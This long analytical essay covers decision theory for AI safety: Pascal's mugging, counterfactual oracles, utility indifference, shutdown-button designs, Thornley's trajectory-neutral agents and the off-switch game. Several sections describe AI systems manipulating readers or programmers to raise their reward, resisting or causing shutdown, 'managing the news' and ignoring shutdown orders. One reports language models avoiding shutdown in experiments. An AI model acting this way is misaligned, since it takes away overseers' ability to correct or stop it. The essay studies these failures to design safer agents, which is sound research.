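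If outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad, a weaker principle leads to a contradiction. It says that if every part of a gamble is better than some fixed outcome, the whole gamble is better than that outcome. Christiano thought this principle so hard to give up that someone committed to unbounded utilities might do better to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities. They would then need a quite different theory that compares uncertain situations directly. He later became more sympathetic to giving up the dominance principles, though he still thought doing so would be jarring.

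Some readers proposed allowing only gambles with finitely many outcomes, which blocks the proof. Christiano replied that even if each decision you face has finitely many outcomes, your parents' decision about how to raise you affected your choices in all the infinitely many decisions you might face. Another reader suggested that very long St. Petersburg games might be less probable than their short descriptions imply, a form of leverage penalty. Christiano answered that under his actual beliefs, the number of happy people there might be already seems to have no finite average.

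He also conceded that unbounded utility is "just a statement about our preferences", and that it isn't clear we are free to reject it. His results show that certain preferences are incompatible with dominance and with using probabilities for infinite gambles, but they don't show which of these to give up.

A similar choice arises in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which is about programs that design their successors. If fitness is bounded above and average utility varies continuously with fitness, expected utility converges when fitness does. If fitness is unbounded, convergence requires a further assumption about either utility or the population's distribution across fitness levels.

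### What a bound costs

Houshalter's objection to capped utilities used a low cap, but raising the cap only moves the problem to larger numbers. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argued that a bound low enough to matter in practice makes the agent insensitive to how many people it helps, while an unimaginably high bound has no practical effect. The author replied that his own bound lies well above his hopes for humanity's future, and that the idea is meant to clarify theory, not to guide everyday decisions.

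The same commenter feared a "utility death", in which an agent near its maximum utility would care less and less about anything new. Another raised what philosophers call the Egyptology objection. If total good has a ceiling, the value of helping people today depends on how much good the past contained, so we may need to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do. Suppose utility is N/(N + 10¹⁰), where N is the number of happy lives that ever exist. Adding a billion lives to an empty universe is then worth about 0.09, while adding them to a universe that already has a trillion is worth about 0.00001, roughly 9,000 times less. An agent weighing those lives against some unrelated good would need to know how many people live in distant galaxies.

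A lower bound on utility also has an unpleasant consequence. Suppose an agent faces a coin toss between a day of happiness for itself and a trillion days of torture for everyone. If the torture already takes the agent's utility almost to the minimum, the agent may agree to make it last forever in exchange for a second day of happiness.

Mennen argues that how much we value saving one person does depend on what happens to others. Suppose Alice and Bob are both in danger and you can save only one. Mennen thinks that learning an exact copy of Alice is safely on her way to a distant planet would be a reason to save Bob, since Alice, unlike Bob, will live on in some form even if you don't save her. The example shows that faraway facts can matter when copies are involved, but it gives little support to the view that a stranger's life matters less because unrelated strangers are happy elsewhere.

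### Did the probabilities move only because the utilities couldn't?

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Yudkowsky and Mennen in December 2017, calling the leverage penalty a crude hack. Like the 2013 commenter, he thought people had adjusted the probabilities only because they took the utility function as given. He proposed changing the decision procedure.

Mowshowitz argues that choosing to pay means choosing to be the kind of agent that pays. Muggers carry guns because people hand over money to gunmen, and an agent that pays anyone who mentions a huge number will likewise attract people who mention huge numbers. Once the mugger has made the sky open, Mowshowitz would pay, because a man who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars than lying, and few impostors could copy him.

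A commenter pointed out that the losses from attracting liars are of ordinary size. If lives count equally without limit and the prior doesn't penalise large stakes, even a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people outweighs those losses. Mowshowitz answered that other agents reason as he does, perhaps including people in the mugger's own world, so his policy also has enormous consequences. But he gave no calculation showing that they favour refusing. Mennen objected that an agent who truly valued all those lives would keep paying false muggers in case one was genuine. Mowshowitz's policy works well for an agent whose utilities are bounded or whose prior already penalises large stakes. He accepted that bounding utility would also solve the problem, but he didn't want to rely on it, partly because an AI acting for a vast number of people might have an effectively unbounded utility function even if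 each person's was bounded.

Mennen had attacked the penalty more directly. In Mennen's example, the mugger opens the sky, then adds that if he is telling the truth about the lives, some unlikely proposition X is also true. Later a third party offers you good odds on X. Mennen thinks you would be tempted to bet, whereas someone who gave the mugger a 10⁹/N chance of honesty would ignore what he said about X. The test is imperfect, because a being who can open the sky might know about X even if he is lying about the lives.

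His objection to rethinking the prior afterwards is stronger. Suppose you expect that, if you saw the sky open, you would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest, and you now put the probability of seeing this at 10⁻¹². Then you should already give him at least a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of being honest, which is vastly more than 1/(3↑↑↑3). Yudkowsky justified waiting for the evidence by arguing that a reasoner with limited computing power can't foresee everything its assumptions imply. But a person who has imagined the scene and knows how they would react has already done that computation.

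### A fact about the world or a preference?

Yudkowsky judged a change to an agent's probabilities by whether it matched reality. In 2007 he considered lowering the probability of hypotheses that require a lot of computation. "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" he asked in *Pascal's Mugging*. If it were true, we should suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computing. In 2013 he wrote that "Maps, ideally, correspond to territories" and looked for a fact about the world that would correspond to the leverage penalty.

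Hanson's reason does concern how the world is, since, as a matter of counting, only a few of N people can have unique power over the rest. But to turn this into a probability about yourself, you have to treat yourself as a random member of the population, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

*More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen's follow-up, imagines an even chance that the universe contains one person or two, and lets everyone in it bet on which. A two-person universe has two people to collect the winnings, so an agent that adds up everyone's gains should bet on it at odds of up to 2 to 1. If we build that factor into the probabilities, a universe with N people gets N times the weight, which exactly cancels the 1/N penalty for being the one person in it with special power. If larger populations get no extra weight, the penalty remains. But only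 an agent that adds up lives without limit needs the penalty, and Mennen argues that this agent should bet as if larger populations had the extra weight.

The argument also doesn't guarantee convergence. A defender of the penalty compares a world with one honest mugger and N people to an equally large world full of liars. Mennen then imagines a world with N² people in which N honest muggers each control N lives, and the defender answers with a world of N² people and only liars. Each move reverses whether the agent should pay, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, because Hanson's reasoning doesn't make the expected population finite. Mennen concludes that an agent with linear utility can't coherently decide to pay or to refuse.

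The multiverse Yudkowsky sketched in *Pascal's Muggle* would avoid this, because its total amount of existence is finite. Every possible program runs as its own reality, simpler programs get a larger share of existence, and someone in a world of N people has 1/N of that world's share. Yudkowsky saw a hint of this in quantum mechanics, where a fixed total of probability is divided among the branches of a process. If existence does come in such shares, the combined penalty is a correct belief about a very strange world. Mennen sees no strong reason to think it does, and points out that since we can't be certain, we would still need preferences for the case in which it doesn't.

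Without such a fact, the shares can only measure how much the agent cares about each person. A commenter on Mennen's follow-up doubted that they are anything more, since a way of weighting experiences can be natural or unnatural but not "physically real or physically not real". Mennen finds such weights hard to justify as preferences. He asks why an experience's location in the universe should matter so much if there isn't literally more of the experience in one place than in another.

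The two repairs are easy to confuse because they can give the mugger's offer the same expected value. Let *p* be the complexity prior of a world in which you alone can save N people. With the leverage penalty, the offer is worth (*p*/N) × N = *p*. An agent that keeps the probability at *p* but values the proportion of people it saves, rather than their number, gets *p* × 1 = *p*. Both agents treat the mugger the same way, before and after he opens the sky, but only the agent with the leverage penalty has to reject the dark-energy equations.

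Hanson's reason satisfies the 2013 rule as far as it goes, and it may justify some reduction in the probability of having extraordinary power. But the evidence doesn't support the full penalty, with its exact 1/N and its guarantee of convergence. Unless existence really is divided into shares, the penalty is a repair to the agent's values presented as a belief. It would do less damage in the utility function, where it wouldn't distort the agent's beliefs about physics. However, it is much less appealing when stated as a preference, because it implies that saving 1,000 people in a universe of 10,000 is as good as saving 800 million in a universe of 8 billion.

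## An AI made to act as if an event will not happen: false belief or indifference

Hanson and Yudkowsky at least hoped the leverage penalty was true. Some researchers have considered giving an AI a belief they know to be false, because holding it would make the AI safer.

Designers might want an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, to answer as if nobody will read its answers. An oracle can affect the world through its readers, and its highest-scoring answer may be a self-fulfilling prediction or one that persuades readers to give it more power. Designers might also want an agent with an off switch to act as if the switch will never be pressed. Most goals are easier to achieve if the agent stays on, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. A designer who overcorrects for this can give the agent a reason to get the switch pressed.

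Designers can make an agent act as if an event will not happen by changing what it believes about the event, or by leaving its beliefs alone and changing its utilities so that it has nothing to gain in the worlds where the event happens.

### An oracle whose answers don't count if anyone reads them

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an oracle that forecasts a company's profits. The company will make a profit of 6 if the oracle publishes no forecast. A published forecast influences investors and customers, so the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. If it predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. The forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts should predict 10.5.

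A designer could prevent this by making the oracle believe that nobody will ever read its answer. Its best forecast would then be 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* gives the same forecast without the false belief. A random device erases a small share of the answers before anyone sees them. When it erases one, an automatic system waits for the company's results and scores the forecast. When it doesn't, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read the answer. The oracle knows that people will almost certainly read its answer, but the answer affects its reward only when they don't.

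Suppose the device erases 1 answer in 1,000, and a forecast scores 100 minus the square of its error. Instead of a forecast, the oracle could write a message that tricks its readers into letting it set its own score, which it would set at 1,000.

| Answer | Expected score if every answer is published and scored | Expected score if the oracle believes nobody will read it | Expected score if only erased answers count |
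|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 6 | 96.76 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Forecast of 10.5 | 100 | 79.75 | 0.08 |
| Manipulative message | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The deceived oracle and the counterfactual oracle rank the answers in the same order, because each score in the last column is a thousandth of the one beside it. This is the limiting case of Armstrong's odds-doubling method, in which the designer multiplies the utilities in some worlds by zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence what happens in the world where people read its answer, because nothing that happens there affects its reward.

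Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to make these forecasts for 26 invented companies, whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. Its error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would have been if nobody had read its answers. A perfectly trained oracle would predict 25 for the most profitable company, which would then make 32.5 if the forecast were published. The network learned only from erased answers, so with an erasure chance of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 500,000 questions to learn from 500 answers.

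The design also restricts what people can ask. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, when nobody has seen the prediction. Users also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle. If they always ask again until an answer survives, investors will read a later forecast whenever one is erased, so each oracle should predict 4.2 plus 0.6 times that later forecast. The only number that all the oracles can consistently give is 10.5, which is again the self-fulfilling forecast.

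*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the agent uses for planning. Users then get every answer, but they can no longer compare a forecast with what happens when nobody reads it.

### When a false belief meets the evidence

Suppose a designer makes an oracle certain that nobody will read its message, and the oracle then receives a reply that quotes the message. Updating by Bayes' theorem requires the oracle to divide by the probability it had assigned to receiving that reply. If that probability was zero, the calculation is zero divided by zero, and what the oracle does next depends on how its programmers handled the error.

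More likely, the designer ruled out only the obvious explanation, that the message arrived in the normal way. The oracle may still have given a one-in-a-billion chance to the wire being tapped. Once it sees the reply, no other explanation is nearly as probable, so it becomes almost certain that someone tapped the wire. It may then start writing for the eavesdropper, which is the kind of behaviour the false belief was meant to prevent. A LessWrong commenter raised this problem against Armstrong's oracle designs, suggesting that an oracle might conclude that its users could read its mind.

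Armstrong feared that false beliefs "may not be stable". A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* asked him to name one situation in which changing the belief and changing the utilities would lead to different choices. Armstrong admitted that changing utilities felt safer because every false-belief proposal he had heard of seemed to fail. He also suggested that a designer who changes one probability must adjust every related probability to keep them consistent. The commenter replied that the normal method, which multiplies the probability of every world containing the event by the same factor, does this automatically and is equivalent to Armstrong's own procedure.

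Armstrong gave a better example in another discussion. An AI with a planted prior of 2/3 that a coin will land heads will move towards 1/2 as it studies the coin, just as the delivery program used the weather records to correct its false belief about ice. If the designer instead doubles the AI's rewards in the worlds where the coin lands heads, it will keep acting as if the chance of heads were 2/3, however much it learns.

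Whether this difference is real depends on how the designer plants the belief. If the designer doubles the odds of every complete world in which tomorrow's toss lands heads, studying the coin today won't correct the bias, because the doubling carries through every update. But practical learning systems rarely store their beliefs as a list of complete worlds. They learn from data about coins, which support a probability of 1/2. Armstrong's worry is therefore reasonable for machines that keep learning, though it doesn't follow from probability theory alone.

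### Whether indifference avoids the same mistakes

The commenter who worried about mind-reading thought Armstrong's method still planted a false belief. Another reader argued more carefully that if an indifferent agent acts exactly like a deceived one, it must also act on the strange conclusions the deceived one would draw.

Suppose the counterfactual oracle somehow stays switched on and sees a reply that quotes its message. It correctly concludes that the message almost certainly arrived in the normal way. The chance that both the device erased the message and an eavesdropper had already copied it is only about 0.001 × 10⁻⁹, or one in a trillion. But the oracle can still gain utility only in that case, so it also starts writing for the eavesdropper.

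Armstrong agreed. The agent would know that it was almost certainly wrong and would still act on the small chance that it was right. His defence was that the agent behaves as intended until it sees such evidence, and that an oracle can be turned off before then.

Indifference also depends on the exact definition of the event. An oracle that values only worlds in which its answer goes "unread" may still value some in which the answer influences somebody, if they meet the technical definition of "unread". Suppose that after 1 erasure in 10,000, a technician finds a copy of the answer in a log. The manipulative message is then worth 0.1 on average after an erasure, compared with 100 for an accurate forecast, so the oracle prefers to forecast. But if it can write at length, it can give the forecast and add a plea to the technician. The plea doesn't make the forecast less accurate and might work,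 so the oracle has reason to include it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, an oracle that must choose from a short list of harmless answers, cannot add a plea.

A further problem arises if the agent can affect the event. In the example above, an oracle that doubled the chance of erasure to 2 in 1,000 would double its expected score, so the designers have to keep the device out of its reach. One LessWrong reader imagined an AI indifferent to all worlds in which John F. Kennedy was assassinated. If it saw even a tiny chance of affecting whether the assassination had happened, it might have an extremely strong incentive to do so.

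### Balancing the shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should neither prevent the press nor cause it. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

They don't think it is enough to penalize the agent for interfering with the button, because the agent would still want to avoid being shut down and would search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition didn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

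In a model by Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its normal utility if they don't press the button and a fixed utility for shutting down if they do. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if this fixed utility is too low, and to cause the press if it is too high.

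Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and there's a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. By giving up 1 unit of normal work, the agent can reduce that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. It will reduce the chance if the payoff for shutting down is below 7.75, and raise it if the payoff is above 10.25. If the agent can manipulate the programmers while giving up almost no normal work, the only safe payoff is 10. An agent whose payoff was far too high might deliberately do harm to alarm the programmers so that they press the button.

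Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a way to balance the two cases automatically. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. The AI's utility function might be too complicated for anyone to work out what the AI would gain by rebelling, so nobody could choose the right payoff in advance. He used the balancing constant described earlier, which makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the event happens. He calculates it from average utilities, separately for each group of possible worlds that share the same history up to the event. For example, if the AI expects a utility of 70 if it survives and 0 if the detonator fires, the constant adds 70 to the utility of every world in which the detonator fires.

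Armstrong proves that, with this utility-side design, the agent's decisions before the event don't depend on how likely the event is. He recommends triggering the detonator with something like a quantum measurement, partly so that the probability stays constant. If the AI worked out beforehand that the detonator was certain to fire, the average for the worlds where it didn't fire would be zero divided by zero, so this design also has trouble with events of probability zero.

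### What the balance costs

The indifferent agent has no reason to cause or prevent a press of the button, but it plans as if nobody will press it. Suppose it manages a firm's money, and there's a 90% chance that somebody will press the button tomorrow. A stranger offers a bet that pays the firm $1 if nobody presses it and costs $1 million if somebody does. On average, the bet loses almost $900,000. The agent takes it anyway, because it gains a dollar if nobody presses the button, and if somebody does, the correction raises its utility to what it would have been if nobody had.

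For the same reason, the agent won't maintain the button. If the button needs a new battery that costs a dollar, the agent prefers to keep the dollar and let the old battery run down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a stricter requirement, that an AI should want to preserve the switch and what it does, even if the AI can modify itself.

Indifference can also fail to stop the agent from seeking shutdown. Suppose a project is equally likely to turn out to be worth 20 or nothing, and the designer calculates a single correction from the average utility of all the worlds in which nobody presses the button. If the agent can arrange for someone to press it whenever the news is bad, the worlds without a press are all worth 20, and the correction raises the utility of the other worlds to 20 as well. This raises the agent's expected utility from 10 to 20 without improving the project. Researchers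 call this *managing the news*. Armstrong's original version avoids it by making a separate correction for each history and by using a random event, but a button press isn't random if programmers press the button because they have just seen bad news.

A version described on LessWrong's page about *utility indifference* has a further weakness. After a press, it adds an offset to the agent's utility, equal to the best result the agent could have expected without the press minus the best it can expect with it. The page reports that an argument by Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein has led people to think this version is flawed, and warns against putting a negative sign in front of a utility function. For example, if an agent could make shutdown look terrible while someone was calculating the offset and then shut down without difficulty, it would be compensated for a loss it never suffered.

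### Thornley's agents

In 2025 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they run. A *trajectory* is one possible run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley's agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, by which he means that it chooses between the latter at random.

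Lacking a preference between two options is different from valuing them equally. If you value pistachio and mint ice cream exactly equally, improving the mint with chocolate chips should make you choose it. Thornley's agent would keep choosing randomly between a short trajectory and a long one however much anyone improved either, so the designer doesn't have to find an exact balance like the payoff of 10 in the earlier example.

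In practice, an agent can rarely be certain when it will shut down, so each of its options gives every possible shutdown time some chance. Thornley assumes that a competent agent won't give up anything to change the odds among outcomes if it has no preference between them, just as a customer with no favourite flavour won't bribe the ice cream seller to rig a prize wheel. It follows that an agent with no preference between shutdown times never gives up anything to make one more likely than another.

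He then makes the standard assumptions that the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for trajectories of any one length, that its preferences are transitive, and that replacing part of a gamble with something the agent values equally doesn't change how much it values the gamble. The designer also sets a common scale for the utilities of trajectories of different lengths. From these assumptions, Thornley proves that the agent ranks gambles by adding up the expected utility given each possible length, without weighting by how probable each length is.

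His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can either allow its shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| Act | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Ordinary expected total | Thornley's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

An ordinary expected-utility agent resists shutdown, while Thornley's agent allows it. Thornley proves that his agent never resists if, for every act of resistance, it could instead allow shutdown and do at least as well at every length and better at one. He thinks this is nearly always so, because resisting uses up resources. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that's the most convenient place. Another is an agent that takes surviving an attempt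 to resist as evidence of its own power. If it would then expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2, resisting scores 10 and beats allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would put little effort into resisting.

Thornley's agent refuses the bet that ruined the firm, because losing $1 million given early shutdown far outweighs gaining $1 given late shutdown, unless the designer gave early shutdown less than a millionth of the weight. But since the agent never spends anything to change the odds of shutdown, it has no more reason than Armstrong's agent to buy a new battery for the button. Thornley aims only for agents that don't resist shutdown, and does not address the repair of safety measures.

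Ignoring the odds of shutdown can also make the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it's still running afterwards. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing is worth $3, but the agent steals, because stealing earns more if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and more if it isn't ($102 rather than $101). Thornley accepts this as a drawback but replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, which they couldn't do if it resisted shutdown.

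He also admits that his agents sometimes manage the news. They might build a robot in advance that will prevent their shutdown if and only if a coin toss goes well for them. In his example, a free robot raises the expected payoff given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, so the agent builds it. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't. This defence therefore depends on how well people can keep such arrangements expensive.

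Thornley's proposal changes the agent's preferences but not its probabilities. No single utility function can represent the new preferences, so the decision rule also changes, and it no longer uses the probabilities of different trajectory lengths.

### Whether the cost is worth paying

Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have since trained agents in simple grid worlds to choose randomly between game lengths. The agents collect coins, and pressing a button makes the game last longer. They learned to choose different lengths about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

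Thorstad thinks this measure of success hides a large loss of performance, which he calls a safety tax. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press the button and collect 1,000 in a long one. A successfully trained agent presses it only half the time and averages 500.5 coins, but it still gets the top score for usefulness because the researchers compare its result only with the best possible one for each game length. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who doesn't pay because he'd rather not have paid whether or not he is jailed, forgetting that paying makes jail less likely.

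Thornley had already considered a similar case, in which a car owner refuses to pay $10 to someone who may otherwise smash the windshield. The owner makes a mistake, because he would rather pay $10 than have a smashed windshield. Thornley's agent has no such preference for a longer life, so its reasoning serves its own preferences. This answers the objection that the agent is irrational, but not the complaint that it performs badly, since its users would usually prefer the 1,000 coins.

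Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the tax. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. In later tests by a team at DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting entirely when told exactly how to comply.

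These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. They are weaker evidence about agents with more to lose, because, as Thorstad notes, nothing in the task would have caused significant harm. Thorstad adds that a request to shut down is itself evidence that continuing would be dangerous, so an agent that cares about the danger might comply just because it has updated its beliefs. The off-switch game, a model of an agent that is unsure what people want, relies on a similar idea.

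### Stated beliefs as a check

A designer can ask each oracle how likely it is that someone will read its answer. An indifferent oracle with a sound world model should answer 99.9%, and the designer can check this against records of how many answers were read, which should be about 999 in every 1,000. If the oracle answered 90%, the designer would know that its world model had a fault. The deceived oracle answers 0% because the designer planted that belief, so its answer can't reveal whether anything else has gone wrong.

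Planting one false belief may also lead the agent to others, which Thornley gives as a reason not to convince an agent that shutdown is impossible. If the agent's beliefs about physics imply that someone *could* shut it down, it might keep the planted belief and revise its beliefs about physics. The designer would then have to work out which of the agent's many false statements followed from the planted belief and which came from an unrelated bug.

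But an indifferent agent's answers are only a good check if it has a reason to answer honestly. As with the program whose forecasting reward was doubled along with its other utilities, the designer must exclude any reward for predicting erasures from the adjustment. If that reward counted only after an erasure, the oracle would do best to predict a 100% chance of erasure.

Armstrong also suggests a way to check the AI's utility function. If the designers have a rough version of it that they can understand, they can take any group of worlds with the same history and check that the average utility is the same whether or not the event happens.

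The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* could pass the test of stated beliefs even though it changes a model rather than a utility function. It erases information only from the model used for planning, so if the agent also keeps an accurate model of the world, the designer can ask it to answer questions using that model.

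## Agents that must learn what people want: when a wrong utility is a wrong belief

An indifferent agent still has the utility function its designers wrote, and indifference only stops it from defending that function against them. The commenter who replied to the 2013 argument had in mind a different kind of agent, whose designers tell it to value outcomes as its owner would. Such an agent has to learn what its own utilities are, so it can be wrong about them in much the same way it can be wrong about ice.

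### Utilities the agent has to infer

Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of an agent that values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. The agent has to study history to find out how much it wants cake.

For an agent that serves people, the relevant facts are about those people. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, models this kind of agent as having a probability distribution over possible values, which it updates as information comes in. It can then score each act *a* by

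value of *a* = P(U₁ | behaviour) × EU₁(*a*) + P(U₂ | behaviour) × EU₂(*a*) + …

Here U₁, U₂ and so on are candidate utility functions, and EU₁(*a*) is the expected utility of act *a* if U₁ is the right one. By Bayes' theorem, P(U₁ | behaviour) is proportional to P(U₁) × P(behaviour | U₁). P(U₁) is the agent's prior, and P(behaviour | U₁) comes from its model of how people's preferences affect their behaviour.

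Suppose the delivery program knows that ice forms one morning in five, but not whether its owner values a crash at −40 or at −10. It thinks the two equally likely, so it values a crash at −25. The mountain road then scores 3 and the valley 4. Next it sees the owner, who also knows the odds of ice, take the valley. He should do that if he values a crash at −40, but should take the mountain if he values it at −10. If the program thinks he makes the wrong choice one time in ten, it now considers −40 nine times as likely as −10 and values a crash at −37.

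If a programmer carelessly gives −40 a prior of 1%, the owner's first trip raises that only to 8%. The program then values a crash at −12.5 and sends the vans over the mountain. The error comes from a bad prior, although a manager who looked at the −12.5 would call it a wrong utility. More evidence corrects it. After the owner's second trip through the valley, the probability of −40 is 45%, so the program values a crash at −23.5 and sends the vans through the valley. The same evidence would not have changed a fixed utility of −10.

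A wrong model of how the owner reveals his preferences can be worse. Suppose he really values a crash at −10 but thinks the road ices over every other morning. He then values the mountain at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, so he takes the valley every day. The program assumes that he knows how often the road ices over and errs at random one time in ten. Each trip multiplies its odds in favour of −40 by nine. If it starts with even odds, after five days they are 59,049 to 1 in favour of −40, the wrong value, and further data only make it more confident. Its utility for a crash is wrong because it has a false belief about what the owner believes.

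### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about utilities can give an agent a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that wants whatever a certain human wants but isn't sure how much she would like a particular act. It can act without giving her a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the act and letting her decide whether to switch it off.

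Suppose the robot thinks the act has a 95% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 5% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. If she never makes mistakes, she will allow the act when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so deferring avoids the expected loss of 1 and is worth 9.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the act could be either good or bad. This advantage depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence of what the act is worth to her. If she vetoed the act at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 4.25.

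Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Deferring is worth

0.95 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.05 × (−20) × *e* = 9.5 − 10.5*e*,

so the robot defers only if *e* is below about 9.5%. Most of the cost comes from good acts that she vetoes by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

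How much human error the robot tolerates depends on how confident it is.

| Robot's probability that the act is worth −20 | Acting at once | Deferring | Defers if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never (indifferent if *e* = 0) |

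Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty about utilities matches the true posterior. A designer could make it more obedient by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but this plants a false belief, which can lead to worse decisions like any other false belief planted to improve behaviour. Suppose the true chance of −20 is 5% and the designer sets it at 20%. The robot will then defer to a human who errs 20% of the time, even though deferring to her is really worth 7.4, which is 1.1 less than acting at once.

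Later work generalizes the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, treat the human as a boundedly rational person who sends messages about her preferences. They too conclude that the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

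The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that the original result needs "implausibly strong assumptions". It assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, is certain that it will update by conditionalization, and has perfect access to what people prefer. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general. An agent can have good reason to refuse free information if it might update badly, or if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as some alternatives to expected utility theory recommend.

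To show what happens without perfect access, Neth imagines an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always right. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. Letting it decide for itself after hearing her answer doesn't help, because with 2% of answers misleading, it would book whatever she said.

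Neth accepts that if the assistant's prior is right, booking without asking is better for her, but he worries about an assistant with a strange prior. The off-switch game appealed to people because nobody knows how to write down a correct reward function, but a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

### A candidate with no probability

The worst prior is one that gives the truth a probability of zero. Suppose several people object to the robot's act, and each has an independent 5% chance of being mistaken. Each objection multiplies the odds that the act's utility is −20 by 19. A robot that initially gave this a probability of 0.1% reaches 87% after three objections and switches itself off. If it started at zero, it stays there however many people object, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior. It then has to conclude that everyone who objected was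 mistaken. If it is also learning how reliable people are, their objections will lower its estimate of their reliability.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a similar failure caused by a typing error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) One path through Carey's game is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 and only she knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot thinks the path is worth 54 when θ is 1, though it is really worth −50. The robot can learn only about θ from her order to shut down. It expects a gain from the path whether θ is 0 or 1, so it continues despite the order.

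The faulty robot may be right about θ and wrong about what θ implies. This looks like an error in its utilities, but we can equally say that the robot gives zero probability to the human's utility being 2 − 52θ. Carey says an erroneous prior would cause the same trouble. In both cases the robot's posterior never converges on the truth.

In another of his examples, the problem starts in the agent's world model. A proposed safeguard makes the agent follow a human's instructions for a trial period, and lets it take over only if it has predicted them accurately. Suppose the agent's model treats a good act and a bad one as a single act. The agent predicts the instructions perfectly, passes the trial, and then does the bad act every time after it takes over.

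Carey's remedy is a small, separately verified module that obeys shutdown commands whatever the rest of the agent computes. In his game, hard-coding obedience raises the human's best expected result from below zero to 0.9. But if a faulty robot can find a path that avoids the button, it takes that path, and the expected result is negative again.

### Fully updated deference

Even without such errors, an agent that is unsure of its utility function may have a better option than deferring to people. *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on LessWrong, points out that the agent could learn what it needs from them and then act on its own.

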